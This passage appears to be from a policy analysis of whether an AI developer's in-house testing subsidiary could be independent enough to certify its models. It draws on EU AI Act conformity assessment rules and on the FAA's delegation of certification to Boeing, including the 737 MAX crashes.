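| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
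| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as education, hiring and critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Depends on the law for that product, which often requires a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set these dates when it amended the AI Act in July. Most of these requirements would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The legislators postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. A system on the market before the new dates generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

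The Act uses the term "internal control" for a provider's assessment of its own system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and checks its design and development process. The assessors don't have to be separate from the developers, so the engineers who built D's hiring tool could assess it themselves, and D could pay them a bonus when it passed. A factory's accredited in-house body has to meet stricter conditions, even if it only checks the strength of a toy.

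Jacobs and colleagues also criticise internal control because the quality management system is checked only once, and no outsider monitors it afterwards. They argue that a single inspection shows little about a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. The Commission can move more of the listed uses to the notified-body route, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

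Accredited in-house bodies might still have a marginal role under the laws on regulated products. AI in such a product is high-risk only if a third party must assess the product. Jacobs and colleagues point out that if the product's own law lets an in-house body do all the checking a third party would otherwise do, the AI is generally not high-risk, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply. The July amendments closed another gap that Jacobs and colleagues had identified, by requiring the assessment of AI in regulated products to cover the provider's quality management system as well as the technical documentation.

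T could not become a notified body for D's systems. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. T could not assess the systems of D's rivals either, because D, its owner, competes with them. A testing company owned by several developers would be ruled out for both reasons. Notified bodies also may not offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement, so even an independent firm could not help D design a system and then certify it.

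Before the 2026 amendments, providers could choose any notified body for most biometric systems. Now a developer that builds such a system on its own general-purpose model must generally apply to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body. The developer still pays that body directly, unlike plants under Gujarat's new rules. The change will affect few systems for now, because biometrics is the only listed use that can require a notified body.

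### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's representatives

American aviation law goes further than either European model, because it lets a manufacturer's employees act on behalf of the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so Congress allows it to delegate the work to qualified private people. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers. Under a 2005 rule, it can instead authorise an organisation, which then picks the engineers. Boeing has had this authorisation since 2009.

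At the start of a project, Boeing submits plans for showing that each part of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to Boeing's unit. Members of the unit then review designs, analyses and tests, and sign on the FAA's behalf that a part complies. The FAA still issues the certificate for the aircraft type. But the unit's members, who may have to refuse approval on the government's behalf, are Boeing employees whose salary and promotion depend on the company.

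By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the inspector general of the US transport department. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a reading from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reported in October 2019 that it had seen signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. In September 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives published results from a survey of unit members that Boeing had conducted in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision.

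The committee has more specific evidence that unit members kept quiet. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Four unit members knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, a unit member agreed with Boeing staff who wanted to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training.

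It is hard to say how much delegation was to blame. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and did not fully explain the change to the FAA, so the agency's own engineers might have missed the danger too. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should keep it. But representatives inside a company are useful because they know things the regulator does not, and in this case they did not pass them on.

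FAA rules already required manufacturers to protect unit members from interference, and Congress strengthened that protection in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. At makers of large airliners, the FAA must now approve each new member of the unit and assign its own specialists to advise members and monitor their work. Supervisors who interfere with a member's official duties face civil penalties. The FAA must also review assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates findings on critical new design features.

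The act also set up a panel of outside experts, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, which left less room for interference. But managers could still retaliate against the unit's members when setting salaries or deciding whom to lay off first.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for a series of safety violations. It said that a Boeing employee outside the company's certification unit had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply. Two weeks later, the FAA let the unit resume issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA had taken that power away in 2019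 for the 737 MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Earlier in 2025, it had renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June.

The FAA's inspectors and Boeing's unit check the same production line in alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare what each finds. This is an unusually good check on the unit. If it finds far fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors do, something is probably wrong with its inspections.

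### Applying the conditions to D and T

Suppose the EU let accredited in-house bodies test AI models, and D wanted T to become one.

T is a separate company, so it is easy to tell apart from the rest of D's business. Article R21 describes the in-house body as part of an "undertaking", which may not include a subsidiary. The rules on user inspectorates fit T better, because they require a separate legal person within a group.

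T would have to stay out of the model's design and production, so many safety teams would have to work differently. A tester who finds that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent often helps to fix it, perhaps by writing examples for further training. If T did that, it would later be assessing its own fix. T could report the problem in detail and test the model again the next day, but D's engineers would have to design the fix, which would slow D down and probably mean losing some good ideas.

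T's reporting lines would matter more than its legal form. If T's chief executive reported to the manager responsible for launching the model, T would almost certainly fail. T would have a better case if its chief executive reported to D's board, or to a board committee with no responsibility for sales. That arrangement is compatible with the control test, but it protects T only from the product team, not from D itself.

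T would also have to give up all its outside customers, whereas the activity test lets a company keep a few. This stricter rule is presumably meant to stop a company's own testers from presenting themselves to the market as neutral. U could not do hacking tests for outsiders either if it wanted the same status.

The pay rule for user inspectorates would bar bonuses for a timely launch. It is less clear whether D could pay T's staff in shares, because the value of D's shares does not formally depend on T's findings, but inspectors must also be free from financial pressure. D could pay T's staff in cash instead, but it might then struggle to attract people who could earn shares on its research teams.

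D could do most of this next month without waiting for any law, but D itself cannot accredit T.

### What AI testing still lacks

An accreditor needs something to measure a tester against. An inspector who checks a pressure vessel can fill it with water, raise the pressure to a set level and look for leaks, and another inspector would do much the same. No agreed procedure of this kind exists for finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so an accreditor would have little to measure T's choices against. The harmonised standards that delayed the AI Act would not provide one, since they mainly cover things like risk management, data quality and record-keeping for high-risk systems.

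Standards could also come too early. If a standard specified today's tests in detail, T could pass its accreditation every year even as the tests became too easy to reveal much about new models. A standard for the testing process might last longer. It could require T to record how many hours it spent on elicitation, which versions of the model it used and which tests it abandoned, so that readers could at least see how hard T had tried.

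The accreditor would also need people who could judge T's work. Jacobs and colleagues note that a body accredited only to audit management systems is not competent to assess technical systems, which is why accreditors add requirements on product knowledge where necessary. An accreditor could likewise confirm that T keeps good records and has suitable reporting lines without being able to tell whether T's hacking tests are any good. Such experts are scarce, so the accreditor would probably have to borrow some from evaluators and government institutes. It could not borrow T's own staff, and ideally it would not borrow anyone who hoped to work for D.

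Finally, a regulator would have to check T's work regularly. The AI Office can demand documents and examine a model itself, but no law requires it to repeat a sample of a developer's internal tests, approve the people who run them or place its own staff alongside them. T's testers have no official duty to tell the Office what they find. The FAA had most of these powers over Boeing before the crashes but made limited use of them. Its Boeing oversight office had just over 40 staff for a unit of about 1,500 people. T is much smaller than Boeing's unit, so a handful of capable officials might be enough to watch it closely, provided they could see its unpublished results and talk to its testers without D present.
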